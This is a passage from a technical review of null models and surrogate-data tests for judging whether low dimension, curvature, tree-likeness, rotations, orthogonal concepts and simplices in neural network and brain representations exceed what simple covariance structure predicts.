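The covariance-matched null estimates a model from the data and draws surrogates from it. Theiler and Prichard, in *Constrained-Realization Monte-Carlo method for Hypothesis Testing*, warn that this can give wrong error rates. The null hypothesis is that the data come from some Gaussian distribution, but the test simulates only one, with the estimated mean and covariance. This works if the test statistic is pivotal, meaning its distribution is the same for every model the null hypothesis allows. If the statistic isn't pivotal, the test's result may depend on errors in the fit.

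Theiler and Prichard's simplest example is a test of whether a set of numbers is Gaussian. One statistic is the average fourth power, $\overline{x^4}$, which grows with the variance. Another is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. The second is pivotal because shifting or stretching the data doesn't change it. They ran 5,000 trials per setting with 39 surrogates each, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. The pivotal statistic achieved that rate, but the rate for $\overline{x^4}$ was practically zero.

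The false positive rate is low because the null distribution is too wide. The surrogate values are centred on a value that already reflects the real data's variance, so an unusually large variance in the real data doesn't make the real value look extreme. But the variance also fluctuates between surrogates, which widens the null distribution. For large Gaussian samples with a variance of 1, the surrogate values have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{96/n}$, while the real value's deviation from their centre has a standard deviation of only about $\sqrt{24/n}$, half as large. A threshold of 1.96 surrogate standard deviations therefore equals 3.92 of these smaller standard deviations, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 0.01%.

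Using $\overline{x^4}$ instead of the pivotal statistic also reduces the test's power. Numbers drawn from a uniform distribution with a variance of 1 have an average fourth power of 1.8, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, a difference of 1.2. With 100 numbers, the difference must be roughly 1.0 to reach significance with the pivotal statistic and roughly 1.9 with $\overline{x^4}$, so it is large enough only for the pivotal statistic.

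Theiler and Prichard instead constrain the surrogates to match chosen statistics of the data exactly. In this example, they shift and rescale each surrogate so that its sample mean and variance equal those of the data. Both test statistics then had the right false positive rate and about the same power.

Shuffling is also a constrained method, because every surrogate contains exactly the original values. The corresponding fitted method is the bootstrap, which draws values with replacement and so repeats some and omits others. To test whether the order of a series matters, Theiler and Prichard used the average product of neighbouring values, which depends on the mean. This statistic performed much worse than a pivotal one with the bootstrap, especially when the true mean was 1 instead of 0, but equally well with shuffling.

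They found the same contrast for time series. Fourier phase randomization keeps the amplitude of every wave in the data, while the alternative is to fit an autoregressive model, which predicts each value from the preceding ones. The Fourier method is a badly overfitted description of the process because it uses $n/2$ parameters for $n$ points. But in a test with a deliberately non-pivotal statistic, it detected nonlinearity that the fitted model missed, and its false positive rate was about 5%. However, constrained surrogates vary too little to provide error bars for the statistic.

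In the covariance-matched null, a surrogate's sample covariance differs from the real one, and some of the difference is systematic. Sampling error makes the eigenvalues more uneven, and a fitted surrogate suffers from it twice, once when the researcher estimates $S$ and again when the computer draws $n$ vectors. For Gaussian draws, the surrogate's participation ratio $P'$ is roughly

$$\frac{1}{P'} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

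If 500 real vectors have a sample participation ratio of 100, their surrogates will have a participation ratio of about 83. This drop matters for dimension estimates because their sampling distributions usually depend on the covariance.

A constrained version is easy to construct. Let $X_c$ be the table after subtracting the mean from every row. Draw a random $n \times n$ orthogonal matrix $Q$ (one that rotates or reflects without changing lengths), restricted so that it leaves a column of ones unchanged. The surrogate deviations are $QX_c$, and

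$$(QX_c)^\top (QX_c) = X_c^\top Q^\top Q X_c = X_c^\top X_c.$$

Every surrogate therefore has exactly the real mean and covariance. Each surrogate vector is a linear combination of all the real ones, which usually removes clusters and other non-Gaussian features. If the real vectors are independent Gaussian draws, multiplying by $Q$ doesn't change their joint distribution, so the test is valid for any statistic. With few items, though, fixing the mean and covariance leaves little to randomize. For example, three points in a plane with equal variance in every direction always form an equilateral triangle, so this null can't test whether three points form one.

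### Nulls that keep dependence between items

Restricted permutation doesn't change the vectors, so it preserves both kinds of dependence and breaks only the link being tested. As in the example of the 20 templates, the researcher shuffles labels within groups if the labels vary there, and otherwise swaps labels between whole groups. In the second case, only groups of equal size are strictly exchangeable, because averages over small groups vary more.

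The groups can also come from a confounding variable. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) asked whether genes that regulate one another lie close together in scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Genes that are active in the same cells tend to lie close together whether or not one regulates the other. Kendiukhov therefore sorted gene pairs into 25 groups, by five levels of coexpression and five levels of the genes' connectivity in a nearest-neighbour graph, and shuffled the regulatory labels only within each group.

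The same work used an AI system to propose and test 141 hypotheses against several nulls. Of the 111 hypotheses that concerned a specific kind of geometric pattern, about 27 were positive under their main null. Fewer than 15 remained positive when the statistic had to exceed the 95th percentile of every null.

The evidence for loops among the gene vectors depended on the null. In lung data, loops exceeded a marginal-permuted null in 11 of 12 layers. But none of 24 tests was significant against a null that randomly rewired the nearest-neighbour graph while keeping each gene's number of neighbours. This negative result is hard to interpret, because a rewired graph need not correspond to any possible arrangement of points.

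For items ordered in time, such as the tokens of a long text, phase randomization can be extended from a single series to vectors. *Learning in brain-computer interface control* does this for brain recordings with many channels. As *Learning in brain-computer interface control evidenced by joint decomposition* (2019) describes the method, it has three steps:

1. Apply a Fourier transform to each channel, which gives an amplitude and a phase at every frequency.
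2. Draw one random phase shift per frequency and add it to all channels.
3. Transform back.

For activations, each coordinate is a channel. Giving all coordinates the same phase shift preserves the phase differences between them, and therefore their correlations at every time lag. Giving each coordinate a separate shift would preserve only the autocorrelations. Both methods work poorly for a text that drifts steadily from one topic to another, because the Fourier transform treats the end of the text as adjacent to its beginning.

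A graph can represent less regular relationships. The researcher links items that share a topic or have similar frequencies and gives each link a weight $w_{ij}$. The graph Laplacian is the matrix $\mathcal{L}$ for which

$$x^\top \mathcal{L} x = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2$$

for any list of values $x$, one per item. Its eigenvectors are patterns over the items. Those with small eigenvalues vary little between linked items, like the broad patterns on a brain map. The randomization then follows the same logic as Moran spectral randomization:

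1. Write the table as $X = VA$, where the columns of $V$ are the eigenvectors and each row of $A$ contains one pattern's coefficients for all $d$ coordinates.
2. Give each row of $A$ a random sign, but leave the constant pattern unchanged so that the mean vector stays the same.
3. Multiply by $V$ again.

The surrogate is $VDA$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of signs. Because $D^2 = I$, the surrogate preserves exactly the covariance between coordinates and the smoothness over the graph for every direction in the vector space. The signs change how the patterns combine, and therefore which items have high or low values.

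*A Graph Signal Processing View on Functional Brain Imaging* (2017) describes this method for activity on a network of brain regions. The method keeps smoothness but destroys effects tied to particular places. *Statistical Testing on Directed Graphs by Surrogate Data Generation* (2026) states the null hypothesis as stationarity on a known graph and extends the method to directed links. *Graph Signal Surrogate Generation for Statistical Testing of Covariance Structure* (2026) uses the surrogates to detect nonzero covariances. For items in groups, *Community-Aware Graph Signal Processing* (2020) replaces the Laplacian with a matrix that describes the graph's communities, and demonstrates the method on a network of airports. No published work seems to use these surrogates on the representations of artificial neural networks.

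The graph should come from outside the vectors being tested. If the eigenvectors instead come from $XX^\top$, the table of dot products between the items' own vectors, flipping their signs only reflects the whole cloud of vectors. The surrogates then have the same distances and angles as the data, so the test can never reject the null. A nearest-neighbour graph built from the same vectors has a milder form of this problem.

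### Retrained and untrained networks

The nulls described so far change the vectors or their labels. Two others change the network that produces the vectors, so researchers can use them to investigate where a pattern comes from.

For word embeddings, Quigley trained the same algorithm on shuffled text. He took 500 million tokens from Wikipedia, shuffled them within blocks of 100 million and put them back into lines of the original lengths. This keeps every word's frequency and the training settings but destroys the contexts in which words occur. Some word pairs still recur because both words are common. Among the first five million tokens, the share of adjacent pairs that occurred more than once fell only from 80% to 60%.

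He made three shuffled copies and trained two algorithms on each copy and on the original, which produced eight models. Training that many models is feasible for older word embeddings but takes a lot of compute for a large language model, and three shuffled copies give only a rough estimate of how much the surrogates vary.

Using a network with random weights takes much less computation. The researcher keeps the architecture, tokenizer and inputs, and either draws new weights from the distribution used at the start of training or shuffles the trained weights within each matrix. Shuffling also preserves the sizes of the trained weights. Both methods remove what the network learned in training but keep the information that the inputs and architecture supply. For example, untrained networks still encode sentence length. They are also an important baseline for sparse autoencoders, a tool for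 finding interpretable features.

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Number of items and dimensions | All other structure |
| Marginal-permuted | Each coordinate's values | Correlations between coordinates, dependence between items |
| Covariance-matched Gaussian | Mean and covariance, apart from sampling error | Clusters, curved shapes, dependence between items |
| Random orthogonal mixing of items | Mean and covariance, exactly | The same as the Gaussian null |
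| Restricted permutation | All vectors, and the group structure of the labels | The link between vectors and labels within the allowed shuffles |
| Shared phase randomization | Correlations within and between coordinates at every time lag | Timing of events, nonlinear patterns |
| Sign flips on an item graph | Covariance, smoothness over the graph | How the graph's patterns combine |
| Retraining on shuffled text | Word frequencies, algorithm and settings | Word contexts |
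| Random weights | Architecture and inputs | The effects of training |

### Rotations in the motor cortex

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem with recordings from many neurons. In 2012, Churchland and colleagues reported that activity in the motor cortex, which helps control movement, rotates while monkeys reach for targets. At each moment, the firing rates of all recorded neurons form a vector, and during a reach this vector turns in a consistent direction within certain planes.

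Their method, jPCA, first reduces the activity to a few dimensions, typically six. It then fits the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Mx, \qquad M^\top = -M.$$

The condition on $M$ makes $x^\top M x$ zero, so the velocity is always perpendicular to the position. The fitted activity can rotate around the origin but can't move towards or away from it. The test statistic is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the velocities that the equation explains.

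Smooth activity can fit this equation fairly well by chance. Firing rates change gradually, neurons are correlated, and similar reaches produce similar activity. Shuffling time points would destroy the smoothness and make almost any recording look significant. Elsayed and Cunningham therefore introduced tensor maximum entropy in 2017 to test whether structure in neural populations is "an expected byproduct of simpler phenomena".

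The data form a three-way table of times, neurons and conditions, such as the directions of the reaches. The method keeps the means and three covariance matrices, one each for times, neurons and conditions. Among all distributions with these properties, it picks the one with the highest entropy, which is again Gaussian. The eigenvectors of the three matrices are patterns over times, neurons and conditions. In a surrogate, each combination of a time pattern $i$, a neuron pattern $j$ and a condition pattern $k$ has an independent random coefficient with variance

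$$\frac{1}{a_i + b_j + c_k},$$

where the numbers $a_i$, $b_j$ and $c_k$ make the three covariances come out right on average.

A rotation requires coordination between these coefficients. If one group of neurons peaks before another in every condition, the activity always turns the same way. In the surrogates, the coefficients are independent, so the activity may turn clockwise in one condition and anticlockwise in another, and a single matrix $M$ can't fit both well.

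In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) applied the test to monkeys and to artificial networks that controlled a simulated arm. In the main task, a force pushed the arm and the monkey or network had to bring it back. The networks received feedback about the arm's joints and muscles. Some also had recurrent connections, which let the units in a layer influence one another over time.

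| Activity during the task | $R^2$ for rotation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial network with recurrent connections | 0.55 | 0.001 |
| Artificial network without them | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Monkey motor cortex, 553 neurons | 0.41 | below 0.001 |
| Monkey somatosensory and parietal cortex, 219 neurons | 0.49 | below 0.001 |

For the first network, the surrogates had a median $R^2$ of 0.27, about half the real value, so covariances alone produce considerable apparent rotation. The real rotations still exceeded the null in every row. The finding may extend to people, since *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* (Stavisky, Willett and colleagues, 2019) reported rotations in the motor cortex of two people with paralysis as they spoke.

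Many researchers had taken the rotations as evidence that connections within the motor cortex generate the pattern of movement. The networks without recurrent connections undermine that inference, because their rotations can only come from their inputs. Kalidindi and colleagues attribute these rotations to the movement of the arm. A joint's velocity changes before its position does, as in a swinging pendulum, so the two form a loop when plotted against each other. Tensor maximum entropy can show that rotations exceed what the covariances predict, but it can't show where they come from.

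The arm signals themselves were harder to test because the simulated arm had only six muscles and two joints, and Kalidindi and colleagues found the test unreliable with fewer than 30 signals. When they kept only as many neurons as there were muscle or joint signals, the result for neural activity was no longer significant. A non-significant result for the muscles would therefore have been weak evidence that muscle activity does not rotate.

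They instead compared the muscle and joint signals with 1,000 random, equally small sets of neurons. In the simulated task, muscle activity had an $R^2$ of only 0.02, significantly lower than the small sets of units, while the joint signals had an $R^2$ of 0.39, similar to the units. In the monkeys, the joint signals fit a rotation better than the equally small sets of neurons did. This comparison controls for the number of signals, but it no longer tests whether the rotations exceed what smoothness and correlation would produce.

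The opposite problem appeared when the networks followed a target moving at constant speed. The rotation fit was poor ($R^2 = 0.13$) but still significant. The null distribution depends on the covariances of the activity, which here evidently produced even less rotation. The p-value alone would not have distinguished this weak pattern from the strong ones.

A more specific null can represent a rival explanation. Bondanelli, Deneux and colleagues (2021), in *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex*, studied 2,343 neurons in mice and found that activity followed circular paths after a sound stopped. They fitted a model in which each neuron has a fixed time course that a sound can only scale up or down. This model reproduced the strong, low-dimensional response to a single sound but not the relations between responses to different sounds, which a model with interacting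 neurons did reproduce. The evidence for interaction therefore came from the relations between responses.

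## Do low dimension, curvature and tree-likeness in embeddings survive matched nulls?

Researchers often describe word embeddings as low-dimensional, curved or tree-like. The statistics behind these descriptions take values that look like evidence of structure even on Gaussian vectors, which have no structure beyond their mean and covariance. Quigley therefore tested two widely used embeddings against covariance-matched surrogates, then trained similar embeddings on shuffled text to find the source of the patterns that the surrogates did not reproduce.

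### Four statistics and their values on Gaussian data

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset, as Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, define it, is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data near any point. The Levina–Bickel method estimates it from the distances $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_k$ between a point and its $k$ nearest neighbours. If the points lie evenly in an $m$-dimensional space, the number within a distance $r$ grows as $r^m$. The logarithm of $r_k/r_j$ then averages $1/m$ over the closer neighbours, so the estimate is

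$$\hat m = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \log\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

Quigley uses 20 neighbours and averages the estimates over all points. In two dimensions, the twentieth neighbour is typically about six times as far away as the first. In 26 dimensions it is about 15% farther away, and in 300 dimensions only about 1%.

The formula assumes constant density within each neighbourhood. In a 300-dimensional Gaussian cloud of 2,000 points, even the nearest neighbour is not much closer than a typical point, so the neighbourhood is nearly as wide as the cloud. The number of points within distance $r$ therefore grows far more slowly than $r^{300}$, and the formula underestimates the dimension. *Geometry-Aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2019) lists this underestimation in high dimensions among the method's main drawbacks. The error also depends on the sample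 size. For Gaussian vectors with a covariance similar to GloVe's, Quigley estimated a dimension of 63.8 from 2,000 points and 31.7 from 50.

Ollivier–Ricci curvature measures how much neighbourhoods overlap. Quigley links each word to its 15 nearest neighbours. For two linked words a distance $d$ apart, imagine a pile of sand for each, with half of the sand on the word and the rest divided equally among its neighbours. Let $W$ be the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. The curvature of the link is

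$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{W}{d}.$$

If the two words have exactly the same neighbours, only the half of the mass on the words themselves has to move, so $W = d/2$ and the curvature is 0.5. If their neighbours are as far apart as the words, the curvature is about zero, and if they are farther apart, it is negative. Neighbourhoods in a Gaussian cloud also overlap, so a positive average curvature is not evidence of structure. In Quigley's Gaussian example, the average rose from 0.067 to 0.231 as the sample shrank from 2,000 points to 50.

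Gromov hyperbolicity measures how far distances depart from those in a tree. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two distances within pairs. In a tree, where distances run along the branches, the two largest sums are always equal. The statistic $\delta$ is half the difference between them, so it is zero for a tree. For the corners of a unit square, the sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, and $\delta$ is 0.41. Researchers usually take the largest $\delta$ over many sets of four points and divide it by the diameter, the largest distance in the data.

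*Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* (Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues, 2019) proposed low values of $2\delta/\text{diameter}$ as a sign that data suit hyperbolic space, a curved space that can hold trees with little distortion. The paper found values of 0.17 to 0.26 for image features and called the data strongly hyperbolic because these values are much closer to 0 than to 1. But Ptolemy's inequality implies that four points in Euclidean space can't exceed 0.59, the value for the corners of a square. The paper's sphere example reached 0.97 only because its distances were measured along the surface instead of in a straight line.

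High dimension lowers the ratio further. Nearly all distances between high-dimensional Gaussian points are similar, so the three sums are similar too and $\delta$ is small relative to the diameter. Gilbert and Yim (2024) warn in *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average* that a researcher could mistake such data for a sample from a hyperbolic space.

Hubness means that a few points are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *GICDM* (2026) explains that Gaussian data have hubs because, in high dimensions, a point slightly closer to the centre than the rest is also slightly closer to nearly every other point. If the hubs are removed, the next most central points become hubs. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) calls hubs that arise only in this way "nuisance hubs", because their neighbours need not be meaningfully similar to them.

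### GloVe and Word2Vec against their surrogates

Quigley drew 2,000 words from each embedding, 200 from each of ten word-frequency bands, and scaled every vector to length 1, which places the words on a sphere. The table compares the real values with the averages over ten covariance-matched surrogates.

| Statistic | GloVe | Null average | Standardized excess | Word2Vec | Null average | Standardized excess |
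|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimension (Levina–Bickel) | 25.9 | 60.6 | −118 | 27.2 | 71.3 | −125 |
| Mean Ollivier–Ricci curvature | 0.167 | 0.075 | +45 | 0.134 | 0.052 | +146 |
| $\delta/\text{diameter}$ | 0.095 | 0.107 | −1.3 | 0.086 | 0.100 | −2.0 |
| Most links to one word | 257 | 195 | +1.6 | 113 | 83 | +2.6 |

The local dimension is far lower and the curvature far higher than the covariance can explain, even with Quigley's allowance for differences between samples of words. These may not be separate findings, because both statistics depend on the same small neighbourhoods and vary together on structureless data.

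Dense clusters explain only part of the curvature. When Quigley removed the three densest clusters from GloVe, 73% of the excess remained, and the local dimension hardly changed. Many of the clusters in the two embeddings were lists from recurring document formats, such as athletes from sports reports and cities from the openings of news stories, and none consisted of colours, animals or emotions.

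Tree-likeness doesn't survive this comparison. On Khrulkov and colleagues' scale, where lower means more tree-like, the two embeddings score 0.19 and 0.17, about the same as the 0.18 they found for points in a hyperbolic disk. But the Gaussian surrogates score almost as low, averaging 0.21 and 0.20. GloVe scores as less tree-like than an isotropic null, by 3.7 standard deviations. A weak hierarchy is still possible, because the real values were slightly below the surrogate average in every sample of words Quigley tested on the sphere. A pooled test over many independent samples could settle whether there is one.

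The GloVe result reverses if the vectors keep their original lengths. The ratio $\delta/\text{diameter}$ is then 0.047, compared with 0.097 for the surrogates, a standardized excess of −5.3. This passes Quigley's usual threshold of 3 but not the stricter one of about 7. One word has 1,553 links, compared with an average maximum of 386 in the surrogates. Quigley's explanation is that many words around a few hubs form a star, which is a tree. The diameter may also contribute, because it was 22 standard deviations above that of the surrogates, and a larger diameter lowers the ratio even if $\delta$ stays the same.

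### Hubs and tree-likeness in current language models

In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) applied covariance-matched and marginal-permuted nulls to the fixed input embeddings of six open language models, linking tokens whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold. A few tokens had far more links than most. Researchers often attribute this pattern to a growth process in which well-connected items attract more links, but Gaussian surrogates had a similar pattern without any growth process. In every model, at least 99 of the 100 most-linked tokens contained no letter or digit, and many were punctuation marks fused with line breaks.

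The surrogate networks were less fragmented than the real ones. The largest connected group contained 2–13% of the tokens in the real networks, 17–55% under the Gaussian null and 36–83% under the marginal-permuted null. Between 26% and 42% of the links joined tokens that differed only in capitalization or surrounding spaces, but after Hu merged these variants, the largest group still held only 3–12% of the real tokens, compared with 22–63% in the Gaussian networks. Covariance and duplicate spellings therefore do not fully explain the fragmentation, though Hu has not established what the remaining small groups represent.

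Claims of tree-likeness in language models often lack a comparison with matched surrogates. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025) cites hyperbolicity values of 0.08 to 0.12 for token embeddings as compelling evidence of hyperbolic geometry. If these are values of $\delta/\text{diameter}$, they are close to those of Quigley's Gaussian surrogates. *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes text embeddings with a relative hyperbolicity of about 0.3 as tree-like. Testing either claim would require surrogates that match the embeddings' covariance and sample size.

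*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures activations in ten models and reports that final layers are usually more tree-like than middle layers. Its only comparison with an untrained network covers one architecture and two datasets. A more basic problem is that the published numbers can't be the quantity the paper defines. It defines its statistic as $\delta/\text{diameter}$ with Euclidean distances, which cannot exceed 0.29, yet it reports medians of 0.4 to 0.7 for final layers and nearly 1 for middle layers. Doubling the statistic, as Khrulkov and colleagues do, raises the maximum only to 0.59. The difference between layers needs recalculating before a null model can help to interpret it.

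### What remains after training on shuffled text

A pattern that exceeds a covariance-matched null could still come from word frequency or the training method. To separate these from the effect of context, Quigley compared skip-gram and GloVe models trained on intact Wikipedia text with those trained on shuffled copies. Skip-gram, part of the Word2Vec family, learns vectors by predicting the words around each word, while GloVe fits vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other.

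Quigley compared each model with its own covariance-matched surrogates. The share of the pattern that remains without context is the raw excess of the shuffled-text models divided by that of the intact-text model. The table gives these figures for vectors of length 1. It includes the correlation dimension, which measures how fast the number of word pairs within a given distance grows as that distance increases. This was measured at distances up to the median.

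| Statistic | Skip-gram, intact | Skip-gram, shuffled | Share | GloVe, intact | GloVe, shuffled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimension | −33.8 | −4.6 | 13% | −21.6 | +4.0 | −19% |
| Correlation dimension | −7.3 | −9.4 | 129% | −3.7 | −4.4 | 119% |
| Mean curvature | +0.101 | +0.092 | 91% | +0.043 | −0.037 | −87% |

On the sphere, the low local dimension depends mostly on which words occur together, which reflects grammar, topic and document format as well as meaning. But when the vectors kept their original lengths, skip-gram retained 73% of its local dimension deficit after shuffling, so frequency and training can produce much of the deficit by themselves.

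In models trained on shuffled text, the correlation dimension was at least as far below its null as in models trained on the original text. A low value at these longer distances is therefore no evidence that an embedding has organized words by meaning. The same applies to the apparent tree-likeness of vectors with their original lengths, which was 122% as large in the shuffled-text models for skip-gram and 110% as large for GloVe.

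Curvature is harder to interpret. Skip-gram models trained on shuffled text reproduced 91% of the excess curvature, but their neighbour graphs were very different from the intact-text model's. The most-linked word had an average of 900 links in the shuffled-text models and 74 in the intact-text model. After shuffling, neighbourhoods overlapped because they shared a few hubs, while in the intact-text model the overlap was spread across the vocabulary. Since different structures can produce the same average curvature, the 91% match doesn't establish that word frequency causes the original excess, and its source remains unknown.

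For GloVe, the curvature excess disappeared after shuffling, which suggests that it came from context. However, the shuffled vectors were also spread over far fewer dimensions, with a participation ratio of 11 instead of 96. Quigley therefore treats the attribution to context as only a bound.

The retraining evidence comes from one corpus, with one intact-text model and three shuffles per algorithm. Quigley did not retrain the released GloVe and Word2Vec embeddings, so the conclusions extend to them only by analogy. Interpreting the percentages as shares assumes that the effects of context, frequency and training are additive. These are also static embeddings, with one vector per word. In a language model, a word's activation changes with the sentence, and its geometry may have other causes.

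### 141 hypotheses about gene representations

Kendiukhov's automated screen covered many more kinds of pattern. It tested scGPT's activations, averaged over cells to give one vector per gene at each layer, and compared some with Geneformer's, another model of gene activity. The data came from immune tissue and two lung datasets.

From weakest to strongest, the nulls were the marginal-permuted null, free shuffles of the regulatory labels, the rewired neighbour graph and the coexpression-matched label shuffle. The strictest test required the real value to beat all of them at once.

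| Stage | Hypotheses remaining |
|---|---|
| Proposed and tested | 141 |
| Result at least in the predicted direction | About 40 |
| Passed the main null for that hypothesis | About 27 |
| Passed the strictest test | Fewer than 15 |

Of the roughly 100 hypotheses that failed the first stage, about 70 were clearly negative and 30 were inconclusive. If all 141 hypotheses were false and each was tested once at the 95th percentile, about seven would pass by chance. Kendiukhov made such false positives less likely by counting a finding as robust only if it held in all three datasets and in two kinds of test with unseen genes. But the AI system proposed many hypotheses as refinements of earlier successes on the same data, so the findings that survived are not independent.

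Many of the tests checked whether a geometric measure helps identify gene pairs in which one gene regulates the other. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen regulatory pair ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated pair, where 0.5 is chance. Measuring distance by how easily a random walk gets from one gene to another improved the AUROC by 0.017 over straight-line distance, a significant gain in all three datasets. Against the coexpression-matched null, the gain shrank to 0.008 and was significant in only one dataset. One curvature measure raised the AUROC by 0.079 and helped in all 24 tests, but it did not exceed the stricter nulls in any of the six combinations of dataset and test type.

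Hyperbolicity failed here too, and Kendiukhov concluded that a tree is the wrong description of these representations. A relationship between local dimension and gene regulation also did not hold for new genes.

The most robust finding came from combining the geometry with a database that records whether a regulator activates or represses each target. Within a community (a densely linked group of genes in the neighbour graph), activated and repressed targets tended to sit in distinguishable positions relative to their regulator. The combination raised the AUROC by 0.094 over an already strong geometric measure, and the improvement exceeded the nulls designed for it in every group tested. The score uses the database's labels as well as the model's vectors, so the finding is not purely about geometry. The broad similarity between scGPT's and Geneformer's arrangements of genes also exceeded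 its null in all three datasets.

In a separate audit, only three of nine groups gave a positive result on the strictest test. The average margin was positive in immune tissue and negative in both lung datasets. Immune cells may have more distinct regulatory programmes, but researchers have also catalogued immune regulation more thoroughly, so missing labels could explain some of the failures in the lung datasets.

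The AI system tried to strengthen the activation and repression result by adding more biological annotations, but this weakened it. The gain in AUROC rose from 0.094 to as much as 0.134, while the groups that passed the null went from all to none. Kendiukhov attributes this to overlap between the added annotations and information that the nulls preserved, which raised the surrogates' scores too.

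## Do orthogonal concepts, simplices and circles in language models survive?

Low dimension and tree-likeness are properties of a whole cloud of vectors, but other claims are about where particular concepts lie relative to one another. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) makes two such claims about the unembedding vectors of Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. The first is that the step from a parent concept, such as animal, to a child concept, such as mammal, is perpendicular to the parent's vector. The second is that the members of a category form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent shape with more corners), as mammal, bird, fish and reptile would for the category animal.

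### Concept vectors from whitened words

The argument for right angles starts from the model's output. Suppose someone pushes the last activation vector in the "animal" direction. Animal words should become more likely, but the odds between mammal words and bird words should stay the same, or the direction would stand for something more specific than "animal". Park and colleagues prove that if perfect concept vectors exist, every animal word has the same dot product with the animal vector, and every other word has a dot product of zero. For a parent $w$ and a child $z$ with vectors $\ell_w$ and $\ell_z$, it also follows that

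$$\ell_w \cdot (\ell_z - \ell_w) = 0.$$

Angles depend on the choice of coordinates. Stretching the unembedding vectors and shrinking the activations to match leaves every logit difference unchanged, so the model's probabilities are the same in both coordinate systems and can't be used to choose between them. Park and colleagues choose coordinates by centring and whitening the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary.

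They take their concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and keep those with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This leaves 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. For each concept, let $m_w$ be the mean of its whitened word vectors and $S_w$ their covariance, estimated with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The concept vector is

$$\ell_w = (u \cdot m_w)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{S_w^{-1} m_w}{|S_w^{-1} m_w|}.$$

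This is a variant of linear discriminant analysis. The inverse covariance gives more weight to directions along which the concept's words have similar values. For the noun hierarchy in Gemma-2B, the cosines between parent vectors and parent-to-child steps were close to zero, as predicted.

### The same shapes from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues sorted unrelated objects into five arbitrary groups of about 100, ran the original code and again found right angles and simplices. They also found simplices for animal categories after replacing Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one. They attribute both results to whitening in a high-dimensional space.

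A short calculation shows why the right angles appear. Treat the whitened word vectors as independent draws with mean zero and variance 1 on each of $d$ axes. The dot product of two different words' vectors averages zero, and that of a vector with itself averages $d$. Now take a child set $C$ of $n_C$ words, all of which also belong to a parent set $P$ of $n_P$ words. The product of the two means has $n_C n_P$ terms, but only the $n_C$ terms that pair a word with itself contribute on average:

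$$E[m_C \cdot m_P] = \frac{n_C\,d}{n_C\,n_P} = \frac{d}{n_P} = E[m_P \cdot m_P].$$

The expected value of $(m_C - m_P) \cdot m_P$ is therefore zero. For Gaussian vectors, the cosine varies around zero with the isotropic standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.022 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. The calculation uses only the fact that the child's words are among the parent's words, so it applies to mammals and animals just as it does to a set of unrelated words and any subset of it.

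Whitening raises the participation ratio of word vectors to $d$. The typical cosine between two randomly chosen words is then about $1/\sqrt{d}$, as it would be for independent vectors, whatever the model has learned. Particular pairs can still be close, so whitening doesn't erase all semantic structure.

The calculation uses plain means, while Park and colleagues' estimator also uses the covariance. This difference hardly matters for independent vectors, because their true covariance is already isotropic, so Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage replaces nearly all of the noisy estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix. The direction $u$ then points along $m_w$, and $\ell_w$ equals $m_w$.

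For real words the shrinkage is only partial, so the result is no longer exact. But the estimator itself also tends to produce right angles. By construction, $\ell_P \cdot m_P = |\ell_P|^2$, and the inverse covariance favours directions in which the parent's words all have nearly this dot product. If they all had exactly this value, any subset of them, meaningful or not, would have a mean $m_C$ with $\ell_P \cdot (m_C - \ell_P) = 0$. The angle could then differ from a right angle only if the child's estimated vector differed from $m_C$.

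### Why a few points form a simplex

Points form a simplex unless one of them lies in the flat space through the others. For example, four points form a tetrahedron unless they all lie in one plane. In $d$ dimensions, up to $d+1$ random points with a continuous distribution form a simplex with probability 1. A simplex is therefore the default for up to 2,049 concepts in 2,048 dimensions.

The simplex is also nearly regular. If four groups each contain 100 random words, the group means have lengths of about $\sqrt{2048/100} = 4.5$ and are almost perpendicular, so the distances between them are all about 6.4, with a standard deviation of about 1.6%.

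Plots of the individual words look convincing too. A word used to compute its group's mean lies about 4.5 units along that mean, because the mean contains a share of the word's own vector. Words from other groups lie around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A plot therefore shows four separate clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, even though the groups are meaningless. New words added to a group would land around zero instead of at its corner.

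A simplex is therefore no evidence about what the model has learned. A corner of the simplex is informative only if words not used to estimate it also lie there.

### The reply and the new baselines

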